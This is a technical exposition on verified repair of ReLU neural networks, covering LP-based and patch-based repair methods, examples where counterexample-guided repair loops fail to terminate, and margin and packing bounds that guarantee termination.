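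### Repair without a loop

If the corners are fixed and there are not too many of them, a solver can impose the property at all of them at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur do this with what they call a decoupled network, which lets them repair any one layer without moving the regions. It contains two copies of the original weights. One copy processes the input as usual, but only to determine which ReLUs are on. The other computes the output, and each of its ReLUs passes on its value if the matching ReLU in the first copy is on and blocks it otherwise. Before the repair, the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

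The repair changes one layer of the copy that computes the output. The other copy stays the same, so the regions do too. The output at any fixed input is linear in the changed weights, because everything before and after them is a fixed linear map. Imposing a linear property at every corner therefore gives a linear program. Solving it either finds the smallest change to that layer that works or proves that none does. The size of a change can be either the largest absolute value among its entries or the sum of their absolute values.

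In one of their examples, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at both 1 and 1.5, and it has a region border at 1. Changing a single weight by −0.2 changes these outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which repairs the whole interval. The linear program checks x = 1 twice, once for each region that meets there, because a repair can change the two linear pieces separately. A decoupled network may therefore jump at a border after repair, which an ordinary ReLU network cannot do. In a controller, a tiny change in a sensor reading could then change the output abruptly.

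The linear program takes polynomial time in the number of corners, so the hard part is listing them. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the regions of an ACAS Xu network only on one- or two-dimensional sets of inputs, so they repaired property φ8 on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space. With more than 150,000 corners, the whole repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7.0 for the linear program. The method could repair only the last layer and reported that no solution existed for any of the others. The repaired network provably satisfied the property they imposed on the slices, but outside the slices it still failed on 290 of 5,466 known counterexamples, all of which the original network had failed.

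φ8 also allows either of two advisories, which a linear program cannot express directly. At each corner, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network preferred there. They state that this stricter property implies φ8, but that is only certain for regions whose corners all get the same advisory. If the corners differ, the middle of the region can fail, just as it does for max(x, 1 − x) − 0.6.

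Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights alone and add a small patch network for each region that violates the property. They call their method REASSURE. It works as follows:

1. From a counterexample, compute its linear region A. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality, depending on whether it is on or off.
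2. Find a linear function p that corrects the output everywhere on A while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. A region can have exponentially many corners, so REASSURE uses linear programming duality to avoid listing them, much like the unknowns tᵢ above. This leaves one linear program of moderate size.
3. Build a support network s that equals 1 on A and drops to 0 a short distance outside it.
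4. Add ReLU(p + K·s − K) − ReLU(−p + K·s − K) to the original output, where the number K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in X. On A this expression equals p, and where s = 0 it is zero.

A suitable p always exists, because p can cancel the network's output on A and replace it with any allowed constant. The paper's example shows why the patched output must be checked at every corner. The network is ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. The output exceeds 2 in part of the region where both ReLUs are active, reaching 3 at the corner (1, 1). The paper's patch, p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers the output there to 2, but at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the same region, it changes a correct output of 0 to −0.3. The patch p = 0.5 − x₁/2 − x₂ has the same largest correction, 1, and keeps the output between 0 and 2 at all four corners.

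Fu and Li prove that if s drops steeply enough, a patch does not change the output on regions that don't touch A, and correct neighbouring regions stay correct. Patching a new region also does not break one patched earlier. REASSURE needs no loop when all the violating regions are known, but it would also make a good removal step in one. Each round would repair the whole region containing the counterexample, so the loop would stop after at most one round per violating region, even with an early-exit verifier.

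In a simplified aircraft network with three inputs and 125 hidden units, an existing tool found 87 regions that violated the chosen property, and REASSURE repaired all of them in 2.5 seconds. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. Decoupled repair also fixed all 87 regions, but accuracy fell to 85.6%. REASSURE makes the network larger, since every patch adds parameters in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of inequalities that define the region. Its proof also covers only the regions already found. If these come from a handful of known bad inputs, other regions may still violate the property, and a verifier has to check the rest of X. As with linear programs in general, the allowed outputs must form a convex polytope, which again excludes φ2 unless it is replaced with a stricter property.

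Fixed regions can also help with properties that compare two inputs. In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues repair global robustness, which requires that small changes to any input in a given set change the output by at most ε. Their method also covers a form of fairness, in which changing only a person's age must barely affect a credit decision. They prove that if two inputs violate the property, the network's gradient is large at some point between them. Since the gradient is constant on each linear region, a mixed-integer program can search for regions with large gradients one at a time, excluding those already found.

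REGLO then finds the smallest change to the last layer that enforces the robustness bound on those regions. This problem is convex, and it always has a solution because setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant. However, the change can increase the gradient on other regions, so REGLO needs a loop. Fu and colleagues argue that the loop must stop because there are finitely many regions and changes to the last layer do not move them. Their argument requires later searches to keep excluding old regions and later repairs to keep enforcing the bound on them.

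The mixed-integer search takes a great deal of computation for larger networks, and sampling random inputs instead gives up the guarantee. In their experiment on credit decisions, Fu and colleagues sampled regions at random and repaired 30 of them. They wanted the outputs for people who differ only in age to differ by at most 0.01. When the property covered all ages, the largest difference that an attack found fell from 1.31 to 0.028, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.6%. The repaired network still violates the property because 0.028 is above the target.

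## Loops that never stop although the verifier is perfect

If the possible counterexamples do not form a fixed finite set, a repair loop can run forever even though the verifier is always right and every removal step succeeds. Examples with only one or two free weights are enough to show how this happens.

### Unbounded inputs

Boetius and colleagues build their first example from one weight θ and all real inputs x, with

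g(θ,x) = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 and J(θ) = max(0, −θ).

The objective is 0 for every θ ≥ 0, so the loop can start at θ = 0. For any such θ, g takes its worst value, −1, at every input x ≥ θ. Once the loop has stored x, a non-negative weight must be at least x + 1 to satisfy the property there. If the verifier always returns x = θ and the removal step picks the smallest non-negative weight that works, θ takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

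The correct weights are θ ≤ −1, and θ = −1 has the lowest objective value among them, 1. The removal step never returns it, because a larger positive weight always satisfies the listed counterexamples with an objective value of 0.

With inputs from 0 to 100 instead, the same run stops at θ = 101, after 101 removal steps. One step would have been enough if the verifier had first returned x = 100, which ties for the worst counterexample. Bounding the input set makes the loop stop in this example, but the number of steps still depends on how the verifier breaks ties.

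Their Proposition 4.2 extends the example to two weights, both open to repair:

g(θ,x) = max(0, θ₁x + θ₂) + max(0, θ₁θ₂) − 1 and J(θ) = max(0, θ₁θ₂).

With θ₁ = −1, this is the one-weight example, so the same divergence can occur. But now there are correct repairs with an objective value of zero, namely θ₁ = 0 with any θ₂ ≥ 1. The loop stops if a removal step chooses θ₁ = 0, but Boetius and colleagues think training is unlikely to hit exactly zero.

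This loop can converge to a correct repair without the network getting any safer along the way. For example, θ₂ can stay at 2 while θ₁ takes the values −1, −1/2, −1/4 and so on, with counterexamples x = 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each new pair of weights satisfies the specification on every counterexample found so far, with an objective value of zero. The weights approach (0, 2), where g equals 1 on every input, yet the worst value of g is −1 in every round. The limit theorem for exchange methods rules this out when inputs are bounded. Here they are unbounded, and the loop would not stop even with a tolerance of 0.9.

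Real removal methods may never get that far. Gradient-based methods get stuck in the removal step because g is flat around the worst inputs, so its gradient doesn't show which way to change the weights. A logic-based solver can remove the counterexamples, but it may raise a single weight each time, which produces the diverging run.

The two-weight network has an unusual architecture because it multiplies its weights together. Boetius and colleagues also give an ordinary fully connected ReLU network that behaves the same way, but there the repair is allowed to change only one bias.

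Some written specifications, such as the published form of φ2, have unbounded input sets, so anyone building a loop should make sure that the verifier also applies the limits of each network's input domain. When a loop fails in this way, its log shows counterexamples that keep growing while the violation stays the same.

### Arbitrary counterexamples

Proposition 4.5 concerns the creeping weight, with g(θ,x) = θ − x on inputs from 0 to 1 and J(θ) = |θ|. The early-exit verifier returns

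x_N = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

in round N, and the removal step sets θ to exactly this value, so θ tends to 1/2 instead of the required 1.

Each reported violation is the difference between two neighbouring terms, which is 1/((N + 2)(N + 3)). After 100 rounds, the reported violation is below 0.0001, while the true worst violation, at x = 1, is still about 0.51. Anyone watching only the reported violations would conclude that the repair is nearly finished. A verifier that also reports a lower bound on V(θ) would expose the problem immediately.

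The sequence looks contrived, and a verifier that returns a violating input uniformly at random does much better. The remaining distance 1 − θ halves on average each round, so after ten rounds it averages about 0.001. The loop still never stops, since the chance of drawing exactly x = 1 is zero, but θ now approaches the right value. This may partly explain why early-exit verifiers work in practice, though nobody has shown that their counterexamples on real networks resemble random ones.

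In a talk on their paper, Boetius and colleagues said that early-exit verifiers remove the guarantee regardless of the model class. That goes somewhat further than the proof, which gives one linear model for which the loop can fail. This rules out a guarantee for any class that contains this model, but classes that exclude it may still have one. For example, if g does not depend on x, removing any counterexample repairs the model.

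### Bounded inputs and most-violating counterexamples

The next example keeps the inputs bounded and always uses the worst counterexample. It is a calculation of the kind that López and Still's (u − x)² + v example suggests, carried over to a ReLU network:

net(x) = 2·ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x) + c, with net(x) ≥ 0 required for x from 0 to 1.

The repair may change only the biases b and c. Write t = −b and s = b + c. For x below t the output is c − x, and for x above t it is x − 2t + c, so on the whole interval

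net(x) = |x − t| + s.

The graph is a V whose lowest point is at x = t, with height s. Let the cost be

J = |s + 1| + 2·dist(t, [0,1]),

where dist is the distance from t to the interval. This cost favours a V that dips to −1, and it keeps the dip inside the interval. A correct network with t in the interval needs s ≥ 0, so its cost is at least 1. Moving t outside by a distance d would allow s = −d, but that saves d in the first term and adds 2d in the second. The optimal cost is therefore J* = 1.

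For a finite list of counterexamples, the output must be non-negative only at the stored inputs. The removal step can place t as far as possible from all of them and set s to minus the distance to the nearest one. The verifier then returns x = t, which is the only worst input. Starting from t = 0 and s = −1, the run begins like this:

| Stored inputs | b | c | Cost | Next counterexample | Violation |
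|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | −3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | −1/8 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

After 2ᵏ + 1 counterexamples, the stored inputs are 2⁻ᵏ apart and the violation is 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The violation falls below 0.001 after 513 counterexamples but never reaches zero. The weights do not converge either, because the dip keeps moving to whichever gap is widest. All five assumptions of the limit theorem hold here, and every limit point is an optimal repair.

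With this learner and this cost function, no choice of counterexamples makes the loop stop. For any N inputs, some point of the interval is at least 1/(2N) away from all of them, so the removal step can always place a dip of that depth there. Getting the depth below 0.001 would take more than 500 inputs, however they were chosen.

More inputs make the slow approach far slower. If |x − t| is replaced by the largest of |x₁ − t₁|, …, |xₙ − tₙ|, which a ReLU network can also compute, and the cost function measures distance in the same way, the stored inputs must come within 0.001 of every point in an n-dimensional box. This takes more than 500ⁿ stored inputs, which is over 3 × 10¹³ for a network with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, describes the same problem on its semi-infinite programming page for discretization methods in general, which work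 with finite lists of constraints. These methods tend to jam near an optimal solution while their subproblems keep growing, and they are efficient only if the inputs have few dimensions.

Storing an input that moves with the decision variables, instead of a fixed input, does help. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) considers constraints at inputs that are affine functions of these variables. Its bound on the number of rounds depends on how many such functions are needed to follow the worst input closely as the variables change. In the two-bias network, the worst input is x = −b, which is an affine function of the weights. Requiring net(−b) ≥ 0 gives s ≥ 0, and the loop stops after this one constraint. In a larger network, the position of a kink involves quotients and products of weights, so a single affine function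 would follow it only approximately.

### What a finite list has to achieve

Boetius and colleagues leave necessary conditions for termination to future work, but one follows from their optimality result. Suppose every removal step finds a global minimiser and the loop stops after N counterexamples. The final weights then have objective value J_N, the minimum subject to the constraints from those N counterexamples. They are also an optimal repair, so J_N equals J*, the minimum for the full problem. Hence the loop can stop only if the constraints at some finite set of inputs give the same minimum objective value as the full problem.

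The two-bias network fails this condition because no list of N inputs forces the cost above 1 − 1/(2N). The one-weight example with unbounded inputs also fails it, and there the costs do not even approach J* = 1, because any finite list of inputs allows a cost of 0.

For linear semi-infinite programs, *Projection* (2013) gives a formula for the best lower bound that finite lists of constraints can reach. If the problem is feasible, this bound equals the optimal value of a dual problem that assigns multipliers to the constraints and allows only finitely many to be non-zero. If the dual value is below J*, adding more counterexamples cannot raise the bound to J*.

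The loop can run forever even when the condition is met. In the creeping-weight example, the single input x = 1 is enough to raise the minimum objective to J* = 1, but the early-exit verifier never returns that input. In the two-weight example of Proposition 4.2, J* = 0, so even the empty list meets the condition, but infinitely many weights minimize the objective, and the removal step can keep choosing incorrect ones. If J_N = J* and the minimizing weights for the list are unique, they must be the optimal repair, and the verifier accepts them.

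The inputs where a nearly repaired network has g close to zero give a rough idea of which case applies. If these inputs are corners of X, they stay where they are when the weights change, and storing them can be enough. If they lie on a border between linear regions that the repair can move, each stored input covers only one position of the border. The log then tends to show clusters of counterexamples with ever smaller violations, and an objective value that keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

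*Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (2026) notes that existing methods often need a sequence of global minimisers to recover an optimal solution in the limit. Neural network repair needs more than convergence in the limit, because its users want a network that passes the verifier.

### Repairing all weights at an ordinary cost

Boetius and colleagues marked one case with a question mark, the repair of all weights of a neural network on a bounded input set with most-violating counterexamples. Their proof of non-termination needs a diverging sequence of counterexamples, which they say is hard to construct inside a bounded set.

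Later papers have left this question open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of termination but says that it has worked for deep networks. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite the same result when they say that repair by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination or progress. They instead repair controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A repair reassigns actions from a finite set, and they prove that the procedure terminates, although it may return "unknown" when it finds no repair that it can certify.

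Taken alone, the two-bias example does not answer the question. It leaves every weight except two biases frozen, and its cost was chosen to make the loop fail. A more usual cost is the squared distance from the original weights. With that cost the same network still fails. Start from b = −0.5 and c = 0.4, where the output dips to −0.1 at x = 0.5. The cheapest correct repair is b = −0.45 and c = 0.45, at a cost of 0.005. The loop produces these weights instead:

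- b = −0.46 and c = 0.42, with a violation of 0.04 and a cost of 0.002
- b = −0.444 and c = 0.428, with a violation of 0.016 and a cost of 0.00392
- b = −0.48 and c = 0.46, with a violation of 0.02 and a cost of 0.004

The cost rises towards 0.005 without reaching it, and the violation does not even fall in every round.

Freeing the remaining weights does not help either. Consider

net(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b) + a′·ReLU(w′x + b′) + c,

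with the same starting network, so a = 2, w = 1, b = −0.5, a′ = −1, w′ = 1, b′ = 0 and c = 0.4. All seven numbers may change, and J is the squared distance from these values. The following calculation does not seem to have appeared in print, so it deserves checking, but each step is elementary.

1. Raising c by 0.1 repairs the network. The cheapest correct repair θ* is therefore at most 0.1 away from the original weights. All networks that close have a single dip in the interval, at the kink x = −b/w.

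2. At its own kink, which we call t*, the repaired network outputs exactly 0. If the output there were positive, the weights could move back towards the original ones and still be correct. Everywhere else in the interval the output is positive.

3. In θ*, b is larger than −0.5. Raising b moves the kink to the left, where the falling part of the graph has not yet dropped as far, so it lifts the dip. With a squared distance, the first tiny change to any weight costs almost nothing, so the cheapest repair uses every weight that helps.

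4. Now take any finite list of inputs. If t* is not on the list, θ* gives a positive output at every stored input, and the weights can move slightly towards the original ones without breaking any constraint.

5. If t* is on the list, lower b slightly instead. At t* the first ReLU is exactly at its threshold, so lowering b only switches it off, and the output at t* stays 0. The other stored inputs still have room to spare. This change also brings b closer to its original value, so it lowers the cost.

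Every finite list of counterexamples thus allows weights with a lower objective value than any correct repair. A removal step that finds a global minimiser will return such weights, the verifier will reject them, and the loop will never stop. The network is fully connected with one input and two hidden units, the property is linear, and the input set is an interval. Boetius and colleagues allow the removal step to return any local minimiser, including a global one. If the calculation is right, their loop therefore has no guarantee of termination in the open case either.

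The calculation does not cover φ2 on the ACAS Xu networks or show how often real repairs end at a movable kink. Other loops could also stop on the same network. A removal step that returns a more distant local minimiser might reach a correct network by chance. The weights in this example stay bounded, so by the limit theorem the worst violation falls below any tolerance after finitely many rounds, and requiring a margin at the stored inputs would let the loop finish with a correct network. The failure depends on the removal step satisfying the property at each stored input with no margin, which an exact optimizer will do whenever that lowers the objective.

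## Adding a margin and weight bounds so that the loop must stop

The two-bias network keeps its loop running because the removal step raises g to exactly zero at the stored counterexamples and no higher. A small change prevents this. Choose a margin m > 0 and let the removal step solve

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ,xᵢ) ≥ m for i = 1, …, N,

while the verifier still checks only g(θ,x) ≥ 0.

For example, take the two-bias network with the squared-distance cost, which starts from b = −0.5 and c = 0.4. Its cheapest repair costs 0.005, and without a margin the loop never reaches it. With m = 0.01, a calculation by hand gives this run:

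| Counterexample added | New b | New c | Cost | Worst value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.456 | 0.422 | 0.00242 | −0.034 |
| 0.456 | −0.4384 | 0.4308 | 0.00474 | −0.0076 |
| 0.4384 | −0.478 | 0.466 | 0.00484 | −0.012 |
| 0.478 | −0.4472 | 0.4484 | 0.00513 | 0.0012 |

The loop stops after four counterexamples with a correct network that costs 2.6% more than the cheapest repair.

### The packing bound

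With a margin m, the loop must stop if three assumptions hold. First, for every input in X, g changes by at most L per unit change in the weights. Second, all weights, including the starting ones, lie in a ball of radius R. Third, every removal step either returns weights with g ≥ m at all stored counterexamples or proves that the ball contains no such weights.

1. Let θ_k be the weights that the verifier rejects in round k, and x_k its counterexample. Then g(θ_k,x_k) < 0.
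2. The weights θ_l of any later round satisfy g(θ_l,x_k) ≥ m, because x_k is on the list. At the input x_k, the two networks therefore differ by more than m.
3. Since g changes by at most L per unit, θ_k and θ_l lie more than m/L apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius m/(2L) around each rejected weight vector. These balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/(2L).
5. In p dimensions, volume grows with the p-th power of the radius. The number of rejected weight vectors is therefore at most

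((R + m/(2L)) / (m/(2L)))ᵖ = (1 + 2RL/m)ᵖ.

The loop ends after at most this many removal steps, with either a verified network or a proof that no weights in the ball satisfy the property with margin m.

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, give essentially this proof for a loop with a tolerance instead of a margin, based on older proofs for cutting-plane methods. Their printed bound lacks the factor 2 because they compute the volume of the small balls as if the diameter were the radius. With one weight, for example, an interval of length 2R has room for about 2RL/m points spaced m/L apart, not RL/m.

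The proof does not use convexity, which Mutapcic and Boyd note they assume only to keep the optimization step tractable. It also does not require most-violating counterexamples, so an early-exit verifier is enough. The removal step can return any weights that meet the constraints, not only those that minimize the objective. But the loop must keep every counterexample, and the removal step must reach the margin at all of them. If training stops without reaching the margin or proving that no allowed weights can, the loop ends without an answer.

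If the creeping weight starts at θ = 0, a margin of 0.1 moves it past 1 after at most ten counterexamples, whichever ones the verifier returns. The packing bound is close to this, at 11, because the rejected weights lie between 0 and 1, which gives R = 0.5 and L = 1.

The packing bound is already loose with two weights. For the two-bias network with the cost that favours a dip to −1, L = √5 and R = √1.25, so with m = 0.1 the bound is 51² = 2,601 counterexamples. With most-violating counterexamples, the loop stops after nine. It first stores 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4, and the dip still reaches −0.025. It then stores the four odd eighths, which leaves the stored inputs 1/8 apart. The removal step can now place the dip at most 1/16 from a stored input, so the dip's height is s = 0.1 − 0.0625 = 0.0375, and the verifier accepts. The optimal repair has s = 0.

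For p = 1,000 weights and RL/m = 10, the bound is 21¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³²². That proves termination but is too large to be a useful estimate of how long a repair will take. Mutapcic and Boyd say that real loops need far fewer rounds. In one of their examples, the design of an array of 40 antennas whose positions are uncertain, the loop met a tolerance of 0.0001 after 20 rounds and had a very good design after ten. In another, starting each optimization from the previous solution cut the total work of 20 rounds from 622 Newton steps to 124. These problems are convex, so it's hard to say how far the results apply to neural networks.

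Some loops need many rounds even with a margin. With m = 0.1, the five-input version of the two-bias network takes at least 5⁵ = 3,125 counterexamples.

### What the weight bounds contribute

A margin alone does not stop a loop whose weights diverge. In the one-weight example with unbounded inputs, the rejected weights 0, 1, 2, 3, ... are far apart, so the example lacks only the bound R. If the repair must keep θ between −10 and 10, the run reaches θ = 10 and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 10. The next positive weight would be at least 11, which is out of bounds, so an exact removal step must return θ = −1, which is correct.

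The bound also needs a finite L, which weight bounds do not always guarantee. In the two-weight example, g contains the product θ₁x. Since x is unbounded, a tiny change in θ₁ can change g by any amount. The loop can therefore still run forever with a margin of 0.1, as θ₁ approaches 0. Each removal step can multiply θ₁ by 0.45 instead of 0.5, and both weights stay small throughout.

L is finite for any ReLU network with bounded inputs and weights, but it may be enormous because the effect of a weight in an early layer grows with the product of the weights after it. If the repair changes only the last layer, L is easy to calculate. The property φ2 compares the score for "clear of conflict" with one other score at a time, so L = √2 · √(1 + H²), where H is the largest Euclidean norm of the last hidden layer's output vector over X.

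The same proof works if R and L are defined using the largest change in any single weight instead of the Euclidean distance. Limits on each weight are therefore enough, and a solver can enforce them directly.

### Margin or tolerance

A loop can use a tolerance δ instead of a margin. The removal step then requires only g ≥ 0, and the verifier looks only for inputs with g < −δ. Again, the values of g for any two rejected weight vectors differ by more than δ at some input, so the packing bound holds with δ in place of m. An early-exit verifier still works if it stops only at violations larger than δ.

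| | Margin m | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|
| Removal step demands | g ≥ m on the list | g ≥ 0 on the list |
| Verifier rejects if it finds | g < 0 | g < −δ |
| Accepted network | satisfies the property | may violate it by up to δ |
| Cost, with exact minimisers | at most the lowest cost with margin m everywhere | at most J* |
| A failed removal step proves | no allowed weights have margin m | no allowed weights satisfy the property |

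The tolerance and margin versions of the loop are mathematically equivalent. Running the loop with tolerance 0.1 on the stricter property g − 0.1 ≥ 0 is the same as running it with margin 0.1 on g ≥ 0. The margin is the natural choice for safety, because a violation of 0.001 in the scores can still make the aircraft take a forbidden action.

A tolerated violation is sometimes easy to remove afterwards. For φ2, lowering the bias of "clear of conflict" by δ raises g by exactly δ on every input, so a network that the tolerant verifier has accepted then satisfies φ2 without further search. This change makes "clear of conflict" slightly more attractive everywhere, so it suits a small δ. It can also break a second property that limits the same score from below.

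Mutapcic and Boyd give a more general correction for convex problems. In repair, it applies when g is linear in the changed weights, as in a last-layer repair of a linear property. Suppose the current network's worst violation is v, and some known network satisfies the property with margin s. Then averaging their weights, with a share v/(v + s) for the known network, gives a network that satisfies the property everywhere. With v = 0.01 and s = 1, the share is about 1%. Because so little of the known network enters the result, it can be one that is safe but has no practical use, such as a network with constant outputs.

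### What a margin costs

When the loop stops with a margin, the earlier optimality result applies to the stricter problem. The accepted network's cost is at most J*(m), the lowest cost of any weights with g ≥ m on all of X, but it may exceed J*. Solving the removal step once more on the final list, without a margin, gives a lower bound on J* and so limits how much the margin could have raised the cost. In the two-bias network with nine counterexamples, the lower bound is 0.9375 and the accepted network's cost is 1.0375, so the cost exceeds J* by at most 0.1. The true difference is 0.0375.

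For convex problems, the cost of a margin shrinks in proportion to it. Schmid and Poursanidis prove this in *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations*. Their argument also mixes two networks. Let θ* be the cheapest repair and let θ′ satisfy the property with a larger margin m′. Moving a fraction m/m′ of the way from θ* to θ′ gives weights with margin at least m. If J changes by at most C per unit change of the weights and the allowed weights are at most D apart, then

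J*(m) ≤ J* + C · D · m/m′.

This requires g to be concave in the weights, which holds for last-layer repairs of linear properties but generally fails when earlier layers change.

Without that condition, even a tiny margin can greatly increase the minimum value of J. In a version of an example by Schmid and Poursanidis, a single weight θ lies between −2 and 2, and g is 1 − θ² when θ is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise, so every allowed weight satisfies the property. With J = (θ − 2)², the best choice is θ = 2, where J = 0. But any positive margin m, however small, forces θ between −1 and 1, where J is greater than 1. Multiplying J by a large enough constant makes this jump as large as one likes. ReLU networks can have similar flat stretches, because a unit that is off outputs zero over a range of weights.

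φ2 avoids this problem even if all weights may change. Lowering the bias of "clear of conflict" by m turns any repair into one with margin m. If J is the squared distance from the original weights and the cheapest repair lies at distance d, the cheapest one with the margin lies at most d + m away, so J*(m) ≤ (d + m)². The limits on the weights have to leave room for the shift.

### Choosing m and shrinking it

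A margin that is too large makes a solvable problem unsolvable. If an output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4, no network can keep it more than 0.2 from both limits, so m = 0.3 is impossible. Weight bounds can have the same effect. In the creeping-weight example with m = 0.1, the removal step must raise θ to 1.1 once the list contains x = 1. If the repair limits θ to 1.05, the removal step proves infeasibility, even though θ = 1 is a correct repair.

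If the repair fails with a margin, the loop should therefore try the same list again with m = 0. If that fails too, no weights within the bounds satisfy the property. If it succeeds, the loop can halve m, keep the list and continue. If some allowed weights have g ≥ m* > 0 on all of X, the halving ends once m ≤ m*, because those weights then satisfy any list. The final margin is more than m*/2 unless the loop started below that, and the packing bound computed with the final margin holds for the whole run. If the best allowed weights only reach V = 0, every positive margin may fail, and a tolerance is the better option.

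A sensible starting value for m is larger than the numerical errors of the solver and the verifier, but small compared with the score differences on ordinary inputs, so that the repair changes few decisions there. A smaller m gains little accuracy and allows more rounds.

In semi-infinite programming, adding a margin is called restriction of the right-hand side, because it replaces the zero in the constraint with a stricter number. In *Deterministic Global Optimization of Semi-Infinite Programs*, Mitsos runs one procedure with a margin and one without to get upper and lower bounds on the optimal objective value. He proves that the method terminates after finitely many steps, without assuming convexity. An implementation in *sipres.gms* (Mitsos, 2009) requires only that the functions are continuous and that some nearly optimal point satisfies the constraints strictly. To compute each bound,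 the method solves two nonconvex problems with a global solver. For a network, one would be a verifier run and the other a removal step solved globally, which is usually intractable if all weights may change.

*Global Optimization of Generalized Semi-Infinite Programs* extends the method to problems in which the set of inputs depends on the decision variables. In repair, this would happen if a property covered only the states that a controller can reach, since changing the weights changes which states are reachable. The packing argument then fails, because new weights can make a stored input unreachable instead of correcting the output at that input. *A note on generalized semi-infinite program bounding methods* (2019) gives a counterexample to the published lower-bounding method and concludes that convergence seems to depend on adding true minimisers of the worst-case problem.

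### Better bounds for convex repairs

Last-layer repairs of linear properties allow much better guarantees than the packing bound. The corner argument already shows that these loops stop, but a network may have trillions of corners.

Schmid and Poursanidis prove that, with a margin, the loop stops even if it discards old counterexamples. It needs to keep only the stored inputs at which the current weights just meet the margin, plus the most-violating input from the latest search. This works because J is strictly convex and, apart from small solver errors, its value never falls from one round to the next. The proof also allows approximate solutions in both steps if the errors shrink towards zero quickly enough. By repeating the loop with smaller and smaller margins, they reach a feasible point where J is as close as desired to its minimum after finitely many steps.

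Oustry and Cerulli (2025), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, prove how fast the loop converges when the search for the worst input is inexact. The counterexample's violation must be at least a fraction α of the worst one, the same condition under which Harwood and colleagues proved convergence without a rate. The constraints must be linear in the weights, J must be strongly convex with constant μ (which is 2 for the squared distance), and some weights must satisfy the property strictly. After round k, with exact removal steps, the cost satisfies

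J* − J(θ_k) ≤ 2B²τ² / (μα²(k + 2)),

and the smallest worst violation in any round so far is at most

27B²τ / (4μα²(k + 2)).

B is the largest length of a constraint's coefficient vector, and τ measures how strongly the constraints raise the optimal objective value. The number of weights p does not appear in either bound, although B and τ may grow with it. If the verifier only has to find a violation at least half as large as the worst one, both bounds are multiplied by four, which may be worthwhile if each run becomes much faster. The rates still hold if the loop merges all old constraints into one average, so memory use need not grow. Oustry and Cerulli leave open how to estimate τ efficiently in advance.

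Combined with a margin, their result covers early-exit verifiers too. The following is a calculation, not a published theorem. Apply the second bound to the stricter property g − m ≥ 0, and suppose that no allowed weights violate the original property by more than W. Any counterexample with g < 0 violates the stricter property by more than m, while the worst violation of it is at most m + W. Every counterexample therefore meets the condition with α = m/(m + W). The loop stops once the worst violation of the stricter property is at most m, which gives fewer than

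27B²τ(m + W)² / (4μm³)

rounds, with τ taken for the stricter property, provided that some allowed weights have a margin larger than m. For small m, if τ stays bounded, this grows like 1/m³, whereas the packing bound grows like 1/mᵖ. It applies only if the property is linear in the changed weights and each removal step finds the minimum, so it does not extend to repairs that retrain the whole network.

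## Choosing a learner with a provable bound on the number of rounds

The packing bound is huge because it must hold whichever weights the removal step returns, as long as they satisfy the list. A removal step can guarantee far fewer rounds by choosing its weights more carefully. Cutting-plane methods from convex optimization always propose the centre of the region of weights that are still possible, so every counterexample rules out a large share of that region.

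In the creeping weight example, g(θ,x) = θ − x on inputs from 0 to 1. If the repair keeps θ between 0 and 1.5, the learner first proposes the centre of this range, 0.75. Any counterexample x is larger than 0.75, so the remaining weights lie between x and 1.5, and their centre is above 1.125. That centre is a correct weight, so the loop stops at the second proposal, whichever counterexample an early-exit verifier picks.

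### The bound for the centre of gravity

With more than one weight, the method requires that, for every input x, the weights with g(θ,x) ≥ 0 form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If the verifier rejects θ_k because of the counterexample x_k, then θ_k lies outside the convex set of weights that pass at x_k, so some flat cut through θ_k has this whole set on one side. The loop discards the other side, which contains no correct repair because every correct repair passes at x_k.

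The centre-of-gravity method, which Levin published in 1965, proposes the centre of gravity of the remaining weights. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. At most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, therefore survives each rejection. This gives a bound on the number of rounds:

1. Let the search start from all weights in a ball of radius R. In p dimensions its volume is c·Rᵖ, where c depends only on p.
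2. After k rejections, the remaining volume is at most (1 − 1/e)ᵏ · c · Rᵖ.
3. Suppose the correct weights in the starting ball include a whole ball of radius r. The loop never discards any of them, so the remaining volume is at least c·rᵖ.
4. Hence (1 − 1/e)ᵏ ≥ (r/R)ᵖ. Taking logarithms gives

 k ≤ p · ln(R/r) / (−ln(1 − 1/e)) ≈ 2.18 · p · ln(R/r).

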